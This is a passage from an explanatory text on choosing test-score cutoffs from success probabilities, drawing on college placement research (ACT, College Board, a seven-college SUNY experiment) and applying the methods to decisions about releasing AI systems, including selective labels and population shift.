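Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let *L*1 be the loss from admitting a student who then fails, and *L*2 the loss from refusing a student who would have succeeded. By the same comparison of expected costs as in the invoice case, admitting a student with a chance of success *p* is better when *pL*2 is larger than (1−*p*)*L*1, which rearranges to:

*p* > *L*1/(*L*1 + *L*2)

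Equal losses give a target of 50%, and a ninefold loss from wrong admissions gives the 90% of the invoice case. At the target, the odds of success equal *L*1/*L*2, so the ratio can go straight into the formula for the cutoff:

cutoff = (ln(*L*1/*L*2) − *a*) / *b*

Each doubling of the ratio raises the cutoff by 0.69/*b*, which is 3.4 points in College Algebra and 7 points in the invoice case. If a company in the invoice case can't tell whether releasing a bad system is five or ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, its cutoff is uncertain by 7 points, however much data it has.

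Correct decisions have value too. *A Four Value Personnel Decision Model* (1970), an ETS research bulletin on remedial placement, assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome and looks for the cutoff score with the highest total value. The rule above still holds if *L*1 is the value of a correct refusal minus the value of a wrong admission, and *L*2 is the value of a correct admission minus the value of a wrong refusal. *L*2 therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. If the invoice company can easily hire people to do the work, it loses little by refusing a good system and should set a high cutoff.

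ACT sets its mathematics cutoff at the score that gives a student a 50% chance of earning a B or higher. If success means a B, this target implies that admitting a student who would fail to reach it is as bad as refusing one who would succeed. The same score gives a 73% chance of a C or higher, so someone who regards a C as success could justify the cutoff only by thinking a wrong admission is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

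The losses also depend on what decision the cutoff is used for. ACT has suggested that states could use the benchmarks to set minimum standards for high school graduation. Refusing a diploma to a pupil who would have managed at college surely does more harm than sending that pupil to a remedial course for a term, so a graduation standard should have a lower cutoff than course placement, even if the curve is the same.

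### Sawyer's model

Richard Sawyer, a researcher at ACT, developed a way to estimate how many mistakes a cutoff will cause. In *Validating the Use of ACT Assessment Scores and High School Grades* (1989), he adapted earlier work on personnel selection to colleges that offer a standard course and a remedial one. He returned to the model in a 1996 paper that Allen cites for the 50% target.

An analyst fits the success curve to students who took the standard course, then applies it to the placement group, which is everyone who needs a decision. A student with a 70% chance of success who scores above the cutoff adds 0.7 to the correct admissions and 0.3 to the wrong ones. If the same student scores below the cutoff, they add 0.7 to the wrong refusals and 0.3 to the correct ones. The accuracy rate is the share of the whole group for whom the decision is correct. *The Effects of Alternative Interpretations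 of Incomplete and Withdrawal Grades on Course* (Ang and Noble, 1993) defines the success rate as the share of admitted students who succeed. The analyst never sees how refused students would have done, so the estimates for them rely on extending the curve below the old cutoff.

Accuracy peaks when the cutoff is set at the score where the chance of success is 50%. Among students with the same score and a chance of success *p*, admitting everyone is correct for a share *p* of them, and refusing everyone is correct for a share 1−*p*. Admitting is therefore more accurate exactly when *p* is above 50%. If the chance of success rises with the score, this gives a single cutoff. The number of students at each score affects the maximum accuracy but not the cutoff.

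The sixty invoice systems show that the cutoff with the highest accuracy can differ from the cutoff with the smallest total loss. The table assumes, as before, that one system scored each whole number from 40 to 99. It also assumes that releasing a bad system is a loss of nine units and that losing a good one is a loss of one unit.

| Cutoff | Systems released | Bad systems released | Good systems refused | Accuracy rate | Success rate | Expected loss |
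|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 21.5 | 0 | 64% | 64% | 194 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 79% | 83% | 68 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.1 | 11.6 | 76% | 90% | 39 |
| 82 | 18 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 63% | 95% | 30 |

A cutoff of 82 has the lowest expected loss in the table, but anyone who judged it by accuracy would reject it, because the company makes slightly more mistakes with it than if it released every system without an evaluation. Nearly all of these mistakes are refusals of good systems.

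A 90% target can apply to the released systems as a group or to each system individually, and the two are often confused. At a cutoff of 70, 90% of the released systems do acceptable work, but a system that scores exactly 70 has only a 73% chance of doing so. Requiring every system to have at least a 90% chance raises the cutoff by twelve points. The loss rule supports this stricter target, because each system should be worth releasing on its own. The group's success rate also depends on how many strong systems it includes. If next year's systems mostly score just above 70, far fewer than 90% will do acceptable work, even if the chance of acceptable work at each score is unchanged.

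Accuracy can also be high because the course is easy. If 95% of students pass, admitting everyone is 95% accurate, so a useless test looks excellent. *Incremental Validity of ACT Assessment Scores and High School Course Information* (Ang and Noble, 1993) therefore also reports how much more accurate the best cutoff is than admitting everyone. In the invoice case, the improvement is 15 percentage points, from 64% to 79%.

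What counts as a failure can move the cutoff more than most statistical refinements do. Ang and Noble used data from four community colleges and fitted the curves twice, first leaving out withdrawn and incomplete students and then counting them as unsuccessful. On a numerical skills test, counting them as unsuccessful raised the typical share of students below the most accurate cutoff from 58% to 81%. Ang and Noble recommend counting a withdrawal as a failure only when the student left for academic reasons. The invoice company would have to make a similar choice about a system that it switched off after a month because the supplier had raised its prices.

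The model assumes that a single cutoff is the best rule, which isn't always true when refused students take another course. Van der Linden's *A decision theory model for course placement* shows that the best rule depends on the probabilities and values and need not send everyone below some score to the lower course. Suppose a remedial course raises the chance of later passing the standard course from 10% to 12% for the weakest students, from 40% to 60% for those in the middle and from 85% to 87% for the strongest. If the extra term is as undesirable as a five-point drop in that chance, only the students in the middle should take the remedial course. A single cutoff that sent them there would also send the weakest students, who gain only two points.

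### The College Board's targets

The College Board's SAT benchmarks are 480 for reading and writing and 530 for mathematics, and each corresponds to a 75% chance of at least a C in related first-semester courses. An earlier SAT benchmark used a 65% chance of a B-minus average over the first year. The current target is close to ACT's in practice, since students at ACT's benchmarks have a 73% to 79% chance of a C. ACT describes its target as a 50% chance of a B, which sounds less demanding.

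For course placement, the College Board leaves the choice to each college, which submits its grades, defines success and receives a table of score cutoffs for different probabilities of success. The College Board's *SAT Placement Validity Study for Sample University* (2021), a sample report with invented data, recommends 50% for a college that wants as many correct decisions as possible. A college may want 67%, 75% or more if a course is expensive to teach. It may go below 50% for a course such as English composition, which can benefit even students who earn a poor grade. Under the loss rule, a 67% cutoff treats a wrong admission as twice as bad as a wrong refusal, and a 75% cutoff treats it as three times as bad. A college therefore implicitly chooses a ratio when it picks a row from the table, although the College Board never asks for one.

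In the specimen's honours mathematics course, the cutoff for a C or better rises from 569 at a target of 50% to 639 at 75% and 709 at 90%. For a B or better, it is 689 at 50% and 793 at 80%, and the rows above 80% are blank because no SAT score is high enough. A college that wanted a probability above 80% should "use the closest probability with a valid (non-blank) cut score". This advice is questionable. A college that needs a 90% chance because a wrong admission is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection would admit students with an 80% chance, which makes sense only if the ratio is four to one. It would do better to look for another measure that can identify students with a 90% chance.

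The College Board accepts as few as thirty students for a study with up to three predictors. With sixty invoice systems, the 95% interval for the 90% cutoff was more than twenty points wide on a 100-point scale, and with thirty it would be about 40% wider. A college may therefore have too little local data to improve on a national curve, unless it combines the two as Allen's hierarchical model does.

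### Equal errors

Some methods don't require choosing a probability. One sets the cutoff where the two kinds of mistake are equal, either in number or in rate.

The number of wrong admissions equals the number of wrong refusals when the number of people admitted equals the number who would succeed. About 38 or 39 of the sixty invoice systems would do acceptable work, so under this rule the company releases the 38 or 39 with the highest scores, which puts the cutoff at 61 or 62. The company could instead equalize the error rates, so that the share of bad systems it releases equals the share of good systems it refuses. Engineers quote this "equal error rate" for fingerprint and face recognition. It gives a cutoff of about 65, where both shares are about 22%.

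Neither version of the equal-errors rule accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is, so the rule is less neutral than it may look. The cutoff also depends on which systems are tested. If the company had evaluated only the forty systems that scored 60 or more, 33 of them would do acceptable work, so under the equal-numbers rule it would release the 33 highest scorers and raise the cutoff to 67. The chance of acceptable work at each score would be the same, so a cutoff based on a target probability would not change.

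### Cutoffs from judged groups

In the contrasting-groups method, teachers name pupils who have and haven't mastered a subject. Analysts often draw the scores of the two groups as separate curves and put the cutoff where they cross, which depends on how large they draw each group. If they draw the groups at their actual sizes, the curves cross where a pupil is equally likely to belong to either, which is the 50% cutoff. If they draw both groups at the same size, the curves cross where the chance of mastery equals the overall share of masters. For the invoice systems, with the accountant's verdicts in place of the teachers', actual sizes give a cutoff of 60 and equal sizes give about 66. Teachers often name only the pupils they are sure about. The relative sizes of the groups are then a poor estimate of the proportions in the population, which makes a 50% cutoff calculated from them unreliable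 for that population.

In the borderline-group method, judges identify the candidates who are only just good enough, and the cutoff is the median of those candidates' scores. The method doesn't need later outcomes or a curve, but it does need judges who know the candidates' work and enough borderline candidates for a stable median.

A poor test moves the cutoffs from the borderline and prediction methods in opposite directions. When scores are only weakly related to later results, borderline people score almost the same as everybody else, so their median is close to the general average. The score that predicts a borderline result moves away from the average, and Ho based his objection to predictive cutoffs on this. Suppose scores and later results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and the standard is *z* standard deviations from the average result. The cutoff, in standard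 deviations from the average score, is *z*/*r* for a 50% chance of success, *z* for equal numbers of errors, and *rz* for the borderline group. The table applies these formulas to Ho's example, where success means finishing above the bottom 30%.

| Method | Share above the cutoff, correlation 0.7 | Share above the cutoff, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | 77% | 96% |
| Equal numbers of errors | 70% | 70% |
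| Borderline group | 64% | 56% |

With the weaker test, the methods differ by forty percentage points, although they use the same standard and the same people. The borderline-group method estimates the score a barely adequate person typically gets. Admission decisions depend on how a person with a given score is likely to do, so the 50% cutoff is more appropriate when outcome data exist. Its leniency in this example is a reason to get a better test, or to require more than 50%.

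### The bookmark method

In the bookmark method, the organisers give the test to many people, estimate how hard each question is, and print the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge imagines a barely qualified candidate, reads the questions in order, and places a bookmark where the candidate's chance of answering correctly falls below a stated level, called the *response probability*, which is often two in three. The cutoff is the ability at which a person has that probability of answering the bookmarked question correctly.

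Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. An ability 0.69 units above the difficulty gives a two-in-three chance, and 1.39 units above gives an 80% chance. Changing the response probability from 50% to 80% therefore raises the cutoff by 1.39 units if the judges leave their bookmarks in place. In theory, the judges would move their bookmarks back to easier questions, and the cutoff would stay the same. To do this, they must be able to tell a 50% chance from an 80% chance for an imaginary person. If they adjust too little, the cutoff depends partly on which response probability the organisers chose.

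A response probability is the chance of answering one test question correctly. It is easily confused with a target probability, which is the chance of success afterwards. A nurse with a two-in-three chance of answering the bookmarked question correctly may have a much higher or lower chance of working safely, and the method does not show which. Using the method for AI systems also depends on the questions having the same order of difficulty for them as for the people or systems whose results were used to estimate difficulty.

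The next table lists what each method requires and the cutoff it gives for the sixty invoice systems, where the available data determine one.

| Method | What it requires | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct decisions | scores and later outcomes | 60 |
| Equal numbers of errors | scores and later outcomes for a representative group | 61 or 62 |
| Equal error rates | scores and later outcomes for a representative group | about 65 |
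| Contrasting groups at equal sizes | scores, and judges who know the candidates | about 66 |
| Loss ratio of nine to one | scores, later outcomes and an estimate of both losses | 82 |
| Borderline group | scores, and judges who can identify borderline candidates | set by the judges |
| Bookmark | answers to each question, judges and a response probability | set by the judges |

The cutoffs that use the company's data range from 60 to 82. This range is about as wide as the statistical uncertainty from having only sixty systems. More data would reduce that uncertainty but would not make the methods agree, because they have different targets.

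### The share above the cutoff

Schools, districts and states often report the share of students who reach a benchmark, which readers may mistake for the share who will succeed. Among the ACT-tested high school graduates of 2012, 67% met the English benchmark, but Allen puts their average chance of a B or better in English Composition at 59%. In science, 38% met the benchmark, but the average chance was higher, at 41%.

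The share of students who meet a benchmark can differ from their average chance of success. On Allen's curve for English Composition, scores of 17, 20 and 24 correspond to chances of about 49%, 59% and 71%. Of three students with these scores, two (67%) meet the benchmark of 18, but their average chance is 59%. Counting students this way treats the one with a 49% chance as a certain failure and the one with a 59% chance as a certain success. The share above the benchmark is higher than the average chance if most students score somewhat above it, and lower if most score below it. The two figures agree only when the cutoff produces as many false positives as false negatives.

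The share of students who meet the benchmark can also change a lot when their prospects hardly change. If the student with a 17 improves by one point, all three meet the benchmark, although that student's chance of a B rises by only three percentage points. A school that wants to raise its share could concentrate on students just below the cutoff and neglect the rest. For the same reason, a company shouldn't use the number of its AI systems that pass the evaluation to estimate how many will do acceptable work.

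Repeated attempts add to the problem. ACT reports that among students in the class of 2025 who took the test more than once, 30% met at least three benchmarks on the first attempt and 53% did so on repeat attempts. Many of them will have learned more in the meantime, but some will have scored higher by luck. Allen fitted his curves to each student's last score, so a college that accepts the best of several scores should expect somewhat lower chances than the curves show. A developer that evaluates a system several times and reports the best result creates the same bias.

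### One cutoff or several measures?

Maruyama (2012), in *Assessing College Readiness*, argues against using a threshold on a single test to represent readiness and recommends several measures instead. A single threshold discards information about students' chances of success. In College Algebra, a student who scores 21 in mathematics has a 44% chance of a B and counts as unprepared, while a student who scores 22 has a 49% chance and counts as ready. A student who scores 36 has a 94% chance but gets the same "ready" label as the student who scores 22.

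This objection is weak for a single yes-or-no decision based on one score. If the curve rises steadily and the losses are known, a cutoff gives the same decision as the full curve for every student. But when someone passes on only the verdict, a college with a different loss ratio can't work out its own decision from "ready", and a tutor can't tell which of the ready students are likely to need help. Allen solves this problem by publishing the probability for each score. In College Algebra, the chance of a B is 19% at a score of 15, 39% at 20 and 64% at 25.

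Combining measures requires more than a list of probabilities for one test. The usual method adds another term to the logistic regression:

log-odds = *a* + *b*1 × test score + *b*2 × school grades

The cutoff is then a value of the log-odds, so a student with strong grades can get in with a lower test score. A college that required students to pass a separate cutoff on each measure would reject some whose strength on one measure more than makes up for weakness on the other.

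The best measure for placing students depends on the decision. Ang and Noble studied grades and test scores at nine public four-year institutions. They found that the ACT score was the most effective single measure for placement in standard courses, though adding high school grades made the decisions more accurate. The number of courses a student had taken in the subject was the least effective. For remedial mathematics, average high school grades gave the largest typical improvement over admitting everyone, at 20 percentage points. *Beyond Correlations* (2013), Sawyer's analysis of data from 192 institutions, finds high school grades more useful than test scores where colleges admit most applicants and require only minimal to average performance. An experiment at seven colleges later tested placement by a combination of measures.

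Allen accepts most of this criticism. He treats the benchmarks only as initial estimates and suggests that a student below the benchmark with acceptable grades could take the standard course with extra tutoring. This is a reasonable defence for a college that has several hundred students a year and can correct its cutoff as their grades come in. It is weaker for a company or regulator that has few past AI systems and might have to rely on the initial estimate for a long time. That company or regulator has more reason to use a second measure from the start, such as a supervised trial on real invoices for systems that score between 70 and 90.

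## What if outcomes are known only for those let through?

Most colleges can check a cutoff only against the grades of students whom the old cutoff let into the regular course. The success curve therefore has plenty of data above the old cutoff and little or none below it. This is called the selective labels problem, and its severity depends on how the college made its earlier decisions.

### Extrapolation and hidden selection

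If the college admitted students by test score alone, those it admitted at each score are a fair sample of everyone with that score. The curve is therefore reliable above the old cutoff, but it may not continue the same way below it.

Suppose the invoice company had turned away every system that scored below 70. It would have outcomes for thirty systems, about 27 of them successes. The standard error of its 90% cutoff would rise from 6 points to about 6.6, because that cutoff, 82, is still well within the range of recorded scores. The standard error of its 50% cutoff would rise from 3.5 points to about 17, because that cutoff, 60, is now below every recorded score. With only about three failures, the company could not show that higher scores were associated with better work, so Fieller's interval would have no limits at either target.

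The company might then conclude that its evaluation is useless. *The Effects of Data Truncation on Estimated Validity Indices for Course Placement* (Schiel and Noble, 1992) describes a similar problem with correlations, which look weaker among enrolled students than they would if the college had not used placement.

The problem is worse if the earlier decision also used information that nobody recorded. Suppose an engineer at the company tried out each system that scored below 70 and let in the ones that impressed her. At a score of 65, the true chance of acceptable work is 62%. If half of these systems impress her and have an 80% chance, while the other half have a 44% chance, the company's records will show an 80% success rate at that score. A company that wants an 80% chance would then set its cutoff at 65, although the correct cutoff is 74. More data of the same kind would not correct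 this error and would make the company more confident in the wrong cutoff.

The 80% is correct as long as the engineer keeps screening, because it describes systems that score 65 and also impress her. It becomes wrong when the company drops her trial and relies on the score alone, which may be why it wanted a cutoff. The company can't detect this kind of selection from the scores and outcomes, so it has to find out how it made its past decisions.

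### ACT's studies of truncated data

Researchers at ACT simulated missing grades by deleting some outcomes from complete data and checking how far the estimates moved. They call it *hard truncation* when no student below the cutoff has a grade in the regular course, and *soft truncation* when some do. Schiel (1998), in *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Success and Other Course Placement Validity Statistics*, considered hard truncation uncommon in practice. He found that estimates stayed reasonably accurate when 40% of the students below the cutoff had no grade, and in some cases when 60% or 80% had none.

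Schiel and King (1999), in *Accuracy of Course Placement Validity Statistics Under Various Soft Truncation Conditions*, examined a more realistic version, in which students just below the cutoff were more likely to enrol than students far below it. They still obtained acceptable cutoffs with moderate truncation (20% to 60%). However, their largest error was 17 points on ACT's 36-point scale, and it occurred with a flat curve even though 330 cases remained.

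In *Validating Two-Stage Course Placement Systems When Data Are Truncated*, Schiel and Harmston (2000) simulated a system in which students who do well on a first test skip the second, so some high scores are missing as well. They generated groups of 100 or 500 students with steep or flat success curves, and repeated each pattern of deletion 500 times. The table shows the most accurate cutoff for four of their groups, on a test with scores from 16 to 99.

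| Students and curve | All outcomes known | Some outcomes below the cutoff | No outcomes below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, steep | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 500, flat | 39 | 38 | 43 |
| 100, steep | 32 | 31 | 33 |
| 100, flat | 35 | 34 | 31 |

In the worst case, a group of 100 with a flat curve and mostly low scores, the cutoff moved from 34 to 46 or 47. Schiel and Harmston conclude that a college risks a serious error only when its curve is flat, its sample is very small and truncation is extreme. They add that a typical error of four points does little harm, since in one group using a cutoff of 38 instead of 34 left the accuracy rate at about 58%. But a test that gives the right decision 58% of the time is not much better than a coin toss, so the position of its cutoff hardly matters.

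These simulations were also easier than real placement. Schiel and Harmston generated the outcomes from a logistic curve, so a fitted logistic curve was sure to have the right shape below the cutoff. They deleted students at random within each range of scores, which rules out hidden selection. The missing outcomes also began right at the cutoff they were trying to estimate, whereas a college considering a much lower cutoff has to extrapolate further.

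In practice, exceptions to a cutoff are rarely random. Schiel and Harmston mention that students below a cutoff may enrol because they feel confident or have done well on another test. These students are probably stronger than others with the same scores. Soft truncation therefore supplies the missing outcomes but may bias them upward. The simulations measured the benefit of having these outcomes but not the bias.

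### The seven-college experiment

The best evidence on real students comes from *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024). The experiment took place at seven community colleges in the State University of New York system that admit anyone who has finished high school. The colleges had been placing students in college-level or remedial courses by test scores, mostly from the College Board's ACCUPLACER.

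For each college and subject, Bergman and colleagues fitted a model to predict success, defined as a C or better, using only students from earlier cohorts who had gone straight into the college-level course. The predictors included test scores, high school grades, years since high school and type of diploma. They used a linear model of the probability because the colleges' placement software could not run a logistic or probit model. Near the cutoffs, the linear model gave similar decisions to a probit model. Test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in passing English and about 10% in mathematics. High school grades typically explained another 10% in each subject.

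The teachers chose the cutoffs using a spreadsheet that each college received. For every minimum probability of success, it listed the share of students the college would admit and the share of those who would pass. In a made-up example, a college that admits 40% of students to English and passes 60% of them could admit 75% at the same pass rate by requiring a 45% chance of success. The teachers generally chose the cutoff that kept the pass rate unchanged, so they didn't have to decide how serious each kind of mistake was. Barnett reports in *Assessing College Readiness Using Multiple Measures* that the mathematics teachers set more cautious cutoffs than the English teachers.

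Between 2016 and 2018, a computer randomly assigned 12,526 new students to placement by the test alone or by the algorithm. Neither the students nor their teachers knew which method had placed them. The researchers recorded the placements from both methods for every student. In the algorithm group, 15% of students received a higher mathematics placement than the test would have given them and 8% a lower one. In English, 49% were placed higher and 6% lower.

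| Result | Test placement | Change with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level mathematics | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
| Enrolled in it in the first term | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it in the first term | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
| Enrolled in it in the first term | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it in the first term | 29.2% | +7.0 points |
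| Remedial credits attempted | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| College credits earned | 16.8 | +0.6 |

The gain in college credits is only weakly significant for the whole group. It is clearer and larger, at 1.3 credits, for students whom the colleges placed in both subjects.

Bergman and colleagues report that pass rates did not fall. Students passed 64% of the college credits they attempted under the test and 63% under the algorithm. The results for first-term English look slightly less favourable. The increases in enrolment and passing imply that about 51% of the additional students passed, compared with 62% of those who enrolled under the test, so the overall rate fell to about 60%. This small drop is still worth accepting for a large increase in access.

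The algorithm also did better where the two methods disagreed. In first-term English, the pass rate was 63% for students whom only the algorithm would have admitted and 50% for those whom only the test would have admitted. In mathematics, the rates were 61% and 44%. Models fitted to selected students therefore identified many capable students whom the test rejected.

*The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) followed the students for up to four and a half years. *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges* (Kopko and Daniels, 2023) reports that students whom the algorithm moved up were about nine percentage points more likely to complete the college-level course than similar students placed by the test, and that those it moved down were five to six points less likely. In a second experiment, reported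 in *Increasing Gatekeeper Course Completion* (Community College Research Center, Columbia University, 2020), moving students up also raised completion within three semesters, by 16 points in English and 11 in mathematics.

### How much the missing outcomes cost

Random assignment also let Bergman and colleagues measure the error that selective labels cause. At one of the seven colleges, the test, the algorithm or both would have admitted 99% of the English students and 93% of the mathematics students to college-level courses. Each student was randomly assigned to one of the two methods, so those courses included random samples of both the students the test would have accepted and those it would have rejected.

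The researchers then compared two models. They fitted one only to students the test would have admitted, as a college without an experiment has to do, and the other without that restriction. They fitted each model to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had been used for testing. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

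| | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the model fitted to students the test would admit | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Error of the model fitted without that restriction | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Correlation between the two models' predictions | 0.22 | 0.94 |

Selective labels nearly doubled the error in English and made almost no difference in mathematics. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives an error of 0.25. The English model fitted to selected students did much worse than that, and the unrestricted English model did only slightly better.

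The English model failed because the relation it had learned did not hold for the other students. High school grades and some of the test scores affected passing less among students the test would have admitted than among those it would have rejected. Some of the extra error may also come from fitting many predictors to fewer students, and the comparison doesn't separate this from bias. The researchers had the test scores the college used for its old decisions, so even this large error probably came from extrapolation alone. An engineer's unrecorded judgement would add hidden selection.

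The result comes from one college, so it doesn't establish that mathematics is generally safe. Still, it shows that the problem isn't necessarily small when a college's model fits the admitted students well.

Outcomes were still missing for students whom neither method would have admitted. In comparing how the two methods treated equally able students from different groups, Bergman and colleagues therefore calculated each result twice, first assuming that all the students with missing outcomes would have passed and then that all would have failed. Black students were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to enter college-level mathematics than white students with the same outcome under the test, and six or seven points less likely under the algorithm.

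This method works well when few outcomes are missing, but for the company that turned away thirty of its sixty systems, it would only narrow the overall success rate to between 45% and 95%.

### Who passes and who benefits

Suppose, as before, that a remedial course would raise a student's chance of passing the regular course from 40% to 60%. If the student has only a 60% chance of finishing the remedial course and going on to the regular one, the chance of eventually passing is 36%, so the student does better without the remedial course. Even an accurate success curve can't show this, because it covers only what happens after admission.

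Bergman and colleagues could estimate benefit because placement was random when the two methods disagreed, as they did for 2,913 students in mathematics and 6,829 in English. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect differs between people, to predict how each placement would change the credits a student earned. Only about 10% of students appeared to benefit from remedial mathematics and 6% from remedial English. Placing everyone where they would benefit most, rather than by their chance of passing, would change 63% of mathematics placements and 21% of English ones.

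These percentages cover all 12,526 students, including those whom both methods would have sent to remedial courses. None of those students could have been randomly assigned to direct entry, so the estimate for them is an extrapolation. They are also the students most likely to need help. The finding is better supported for students near the cutoffs. CAPR's *Evaluation of Alternative Placement Systems and Student Outcomes*, from the centre that ran the experiment, reports that students did better when they started in college-level courses, whether or not the algorithm predicted success. Kopko and colleagues also conclude that standalone remedial courses can do harm.

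### Released and withheld AI systems

AI developers have the same gap in their records, because they see outcomes in use only for the systems they release. On tests of useful work, the missing outcomes are mostly at low scores, but on tests of dangerous abilities they are at high scores, where a developer most needs to know the chance of harm.

Suppose a developer withholds a model from public release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. The developer has those test results, but as long as it withholds the model, nobody will observe how often the same behaviour would have caused harm among the public. The outcome data will therefore look the same whether the decision prevented harm or was too cautious.

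Developers may weigh staff judgement and private test results alongside a score when deciding whether to release a model. The high-scoring models they release are then the ones they trusted for other reasons, so a curve fitted to those models will underestimate the danger of a typical model with the same score.

Safeguards distort outcome data even when a developer releases every system. Suppose that, without safeguards, a system that scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability has a 12% chance of causing harm and one that scores 60 has a 50% chance. If the developer puts filters on every system that scores above 50, and the filters prevent 95% of the harm, the chance for the system that scores 60 drops to 2.5%. A curve fitted to these outcomes would show harm becoming less likely as dangerous ability rises. A developer that removed the filters because of this curve would raise that system's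 chance of causing harm back to 50%.

The developer should record the safeguards with each outcome and treat the system and its safeguards as one case. The resulting curve can help the developer decide whether to release another system with the same safeguards. Predicting harm without those safeguards requires outcomes from systems that lacked them.

### Limited trials and staged release

The most direct remedy is to let through some cases that the old cutoff would have stopped. Suppose the company that turned away every system below 70 now tries ten more, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 68. The standard error of its 50% cutoff falls from about 17 points to 6. The 90% cutoff hardly becomes more precise, but Fieller's interval for it becomes finite, although it still extends beyond the top of the scale. The company can also now show that higher scores go with better work. About five of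 the ten systems would do poor work, so someone has to check what they produce. The accountant should judge the work before anyone corrects it, since otherwise the recorded outcome would partly reflect the checker's corrections.

The company should choose the ten at random from the systems at each score. If it picks the most promising ones, it repeats the engineer's hidden selection. It can try fewer systems near 50, where failures are more likely, than near 70, because a choice that depends only on the score doesn't bias the curve. It should record each system's chance of entering the trial. Then, when it estimates the overall success rate, it can count a system that had a one-in-five chance as five systems. The trial results can also help recalibrate an existing curve.

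In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group of users first and widens access if the results are acceptable. This produces outcome data for a model the developer would otherwise withhold, while limiting how many people a failure can affect. If 300 independent uses cause no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm among such uses is below about 1%. But first users are often vetted customers under close monitoring, so their results provide little evidence about what would happen with people who want the model to do harm. The 300 uses also all involve the same model, so they add only one case to a curve that compares models.

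If a harm is unacceptable even once, a developer can't release a withheld model to see whether the harm occurs. The developer can instead run the model in a closed environment and record whether the model attempts a forbidden action against simulated targets. This provides outcomes at scores where there are none from actual use, but a curve fitted to them predicts attempts under test conditions. To estimate the chance of real harm, the developer also needs the chance that an attempt in the test would correspond to one in use, and the chance that such an attempt would succeed.

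## How far does a cutoff move when the population changes?

Even complete outcome data describe only the population they came from. If next year's systems or students differ from last year's, the cutoff may have to move, and how far depends on how the relation between scores and outcomes has changed.

### When only the mix of scores changes

Under covariate shift, the chance of success at each score stays the same, so the true cutoff does not move. The share of people who reach it can still change a lot. Allen mentions states that start giving the ACT to every student. The average score then tends to fall, and fewer students meet the benchmarks, even if the benchmarks are still correct.

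The estimated cutoff can move even when the true one doesn't, because the fitted curve may have the wrong shape. Suppose that in the invoice case the log-odds of acceptable work rise by 0.1 per point up to a score of 70, as before, but by only 0.05 per point above that. The true 90% cutoff is then 94. A company whose past systems all scored below 70 would extend the steeper part of the curve and set its cutoff at 82, where the true chance of acceptable work is 83%. A company whose systems all scored above 70 would get 94. A company with systems in both ranges would get a figure in between, because one straight line can't follow the bend. More data from the same score ranges would not make these estimates agree. An analyst who compared them might conclude that the evaluation had become worse at predicting acceptable work, when only the mix of scores had changed.

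### When the overall success rate changes

To find out how far label shift moves the cutoff, an analyst can use Bayes' theorem, which gives the odds of success at any score:

odds at a score = overall odds × (frequency of the score among successes / its frequency among failures)

The ratio in brackets stays the same in label shift, so the odds at every score change by the same factor as the overall odds. On the log-odds scale, the whole line moves up or down by a distance *d* and keeps its slope:

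*d* = logit(new rate) − logit(old rate)

change in the cutoff = −*d*/*b*

In College Algebra, 48.9% of Allen's students earned a B or better. If that rate fell to 40% through label shift, *d* would be −0.36. With a slope of 0.204, the cutoff would rise by about 1.8 points at every target probability, from 22.1 to 23.9 for a 50% chance and from 32.9 to 34.7 for a 90% chance. If a college kept the old 50% cutoff, students scoring at that cutoff would have a 41% chance of earning a B or better.

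Cutoffs on weaker tests move further. On ACT's English test, which has a slope of 0.132, the same change in log-odds would move the cutoff by 2.7 points. Cutoffs for rare outcomes can also move a lot, because doubling a small rate adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. If a rare harm became twice as common among AI systems, a developer using an evaluation with a slope of 0.1 would have to lower its cutoff for dangerous ability by about 7 points to tolerate the same probability of harm.

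The formula gives the right answer only if label shift caused the change. The same fall in the College Algebra success rate could have other causes, and each requires a different cutoff.

| Cause of the fall from 48.9% to 40% | What stays the same | Change in the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| More students with low scores enrol | chance of a B at each score | none |
| Label shift | spread of scores within successes and within failures | up 1.8 points |
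| Teachers mark more strictly | mix of scores | up about 2 points |

The last figure assumes that stricter marking lowers the log-odds equally at every score and that scores have a standard deviation of about four points.

Label shift might apply to a batch of AI systems, as it does to influenza, if some have a hidden defect that makes them fail at the job and the share of defective systems rises. It applies less well to students, because whether they pass depends partly on what happens after the test.

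### When the curve itself changes

After a conditional shift, a curve that is still logistic has a new intercept, a new slope *b*′ or both, and the usual formula gives its cutoffs. If only the intercept changes, every cutoff moves by the same distance, as with stricter marking. If the slope changes too, the two curves cross at some score *c*, where the chance of success is the same as before, and the movement depends on how far the old cutoff was from *c*:

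new cutoff = *c* + (*b*/*b*′) × (old cutoff − *c*)

Suppose the slope in the invoice case halves from 0.1 to 0.05, but systems that score 60 still have a 50% chance. This could happen if next year's work depends less on the skills in the evaluation. Every cutoff is then twice as far from 60. The 90% cutoff rises from 82 to 104, which is above the top of the scale, and the 10% cutoff falls from 38 to 16. The 50% cutoff stays at 60, so a company that checked only that cutoff would miss the change.

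### Noisy scores

Conditional shift can occur even when success requires exactly the same ability as before. Every score contains some luck, such as which questions happened to come up. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences in ability. If the reliability is *R* and the average score in the population is *m*, the expected ability of a system that scores *x*, measured on the same scale, is:

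expected ability = *R* × *x* + (1 − *R*) × *m*

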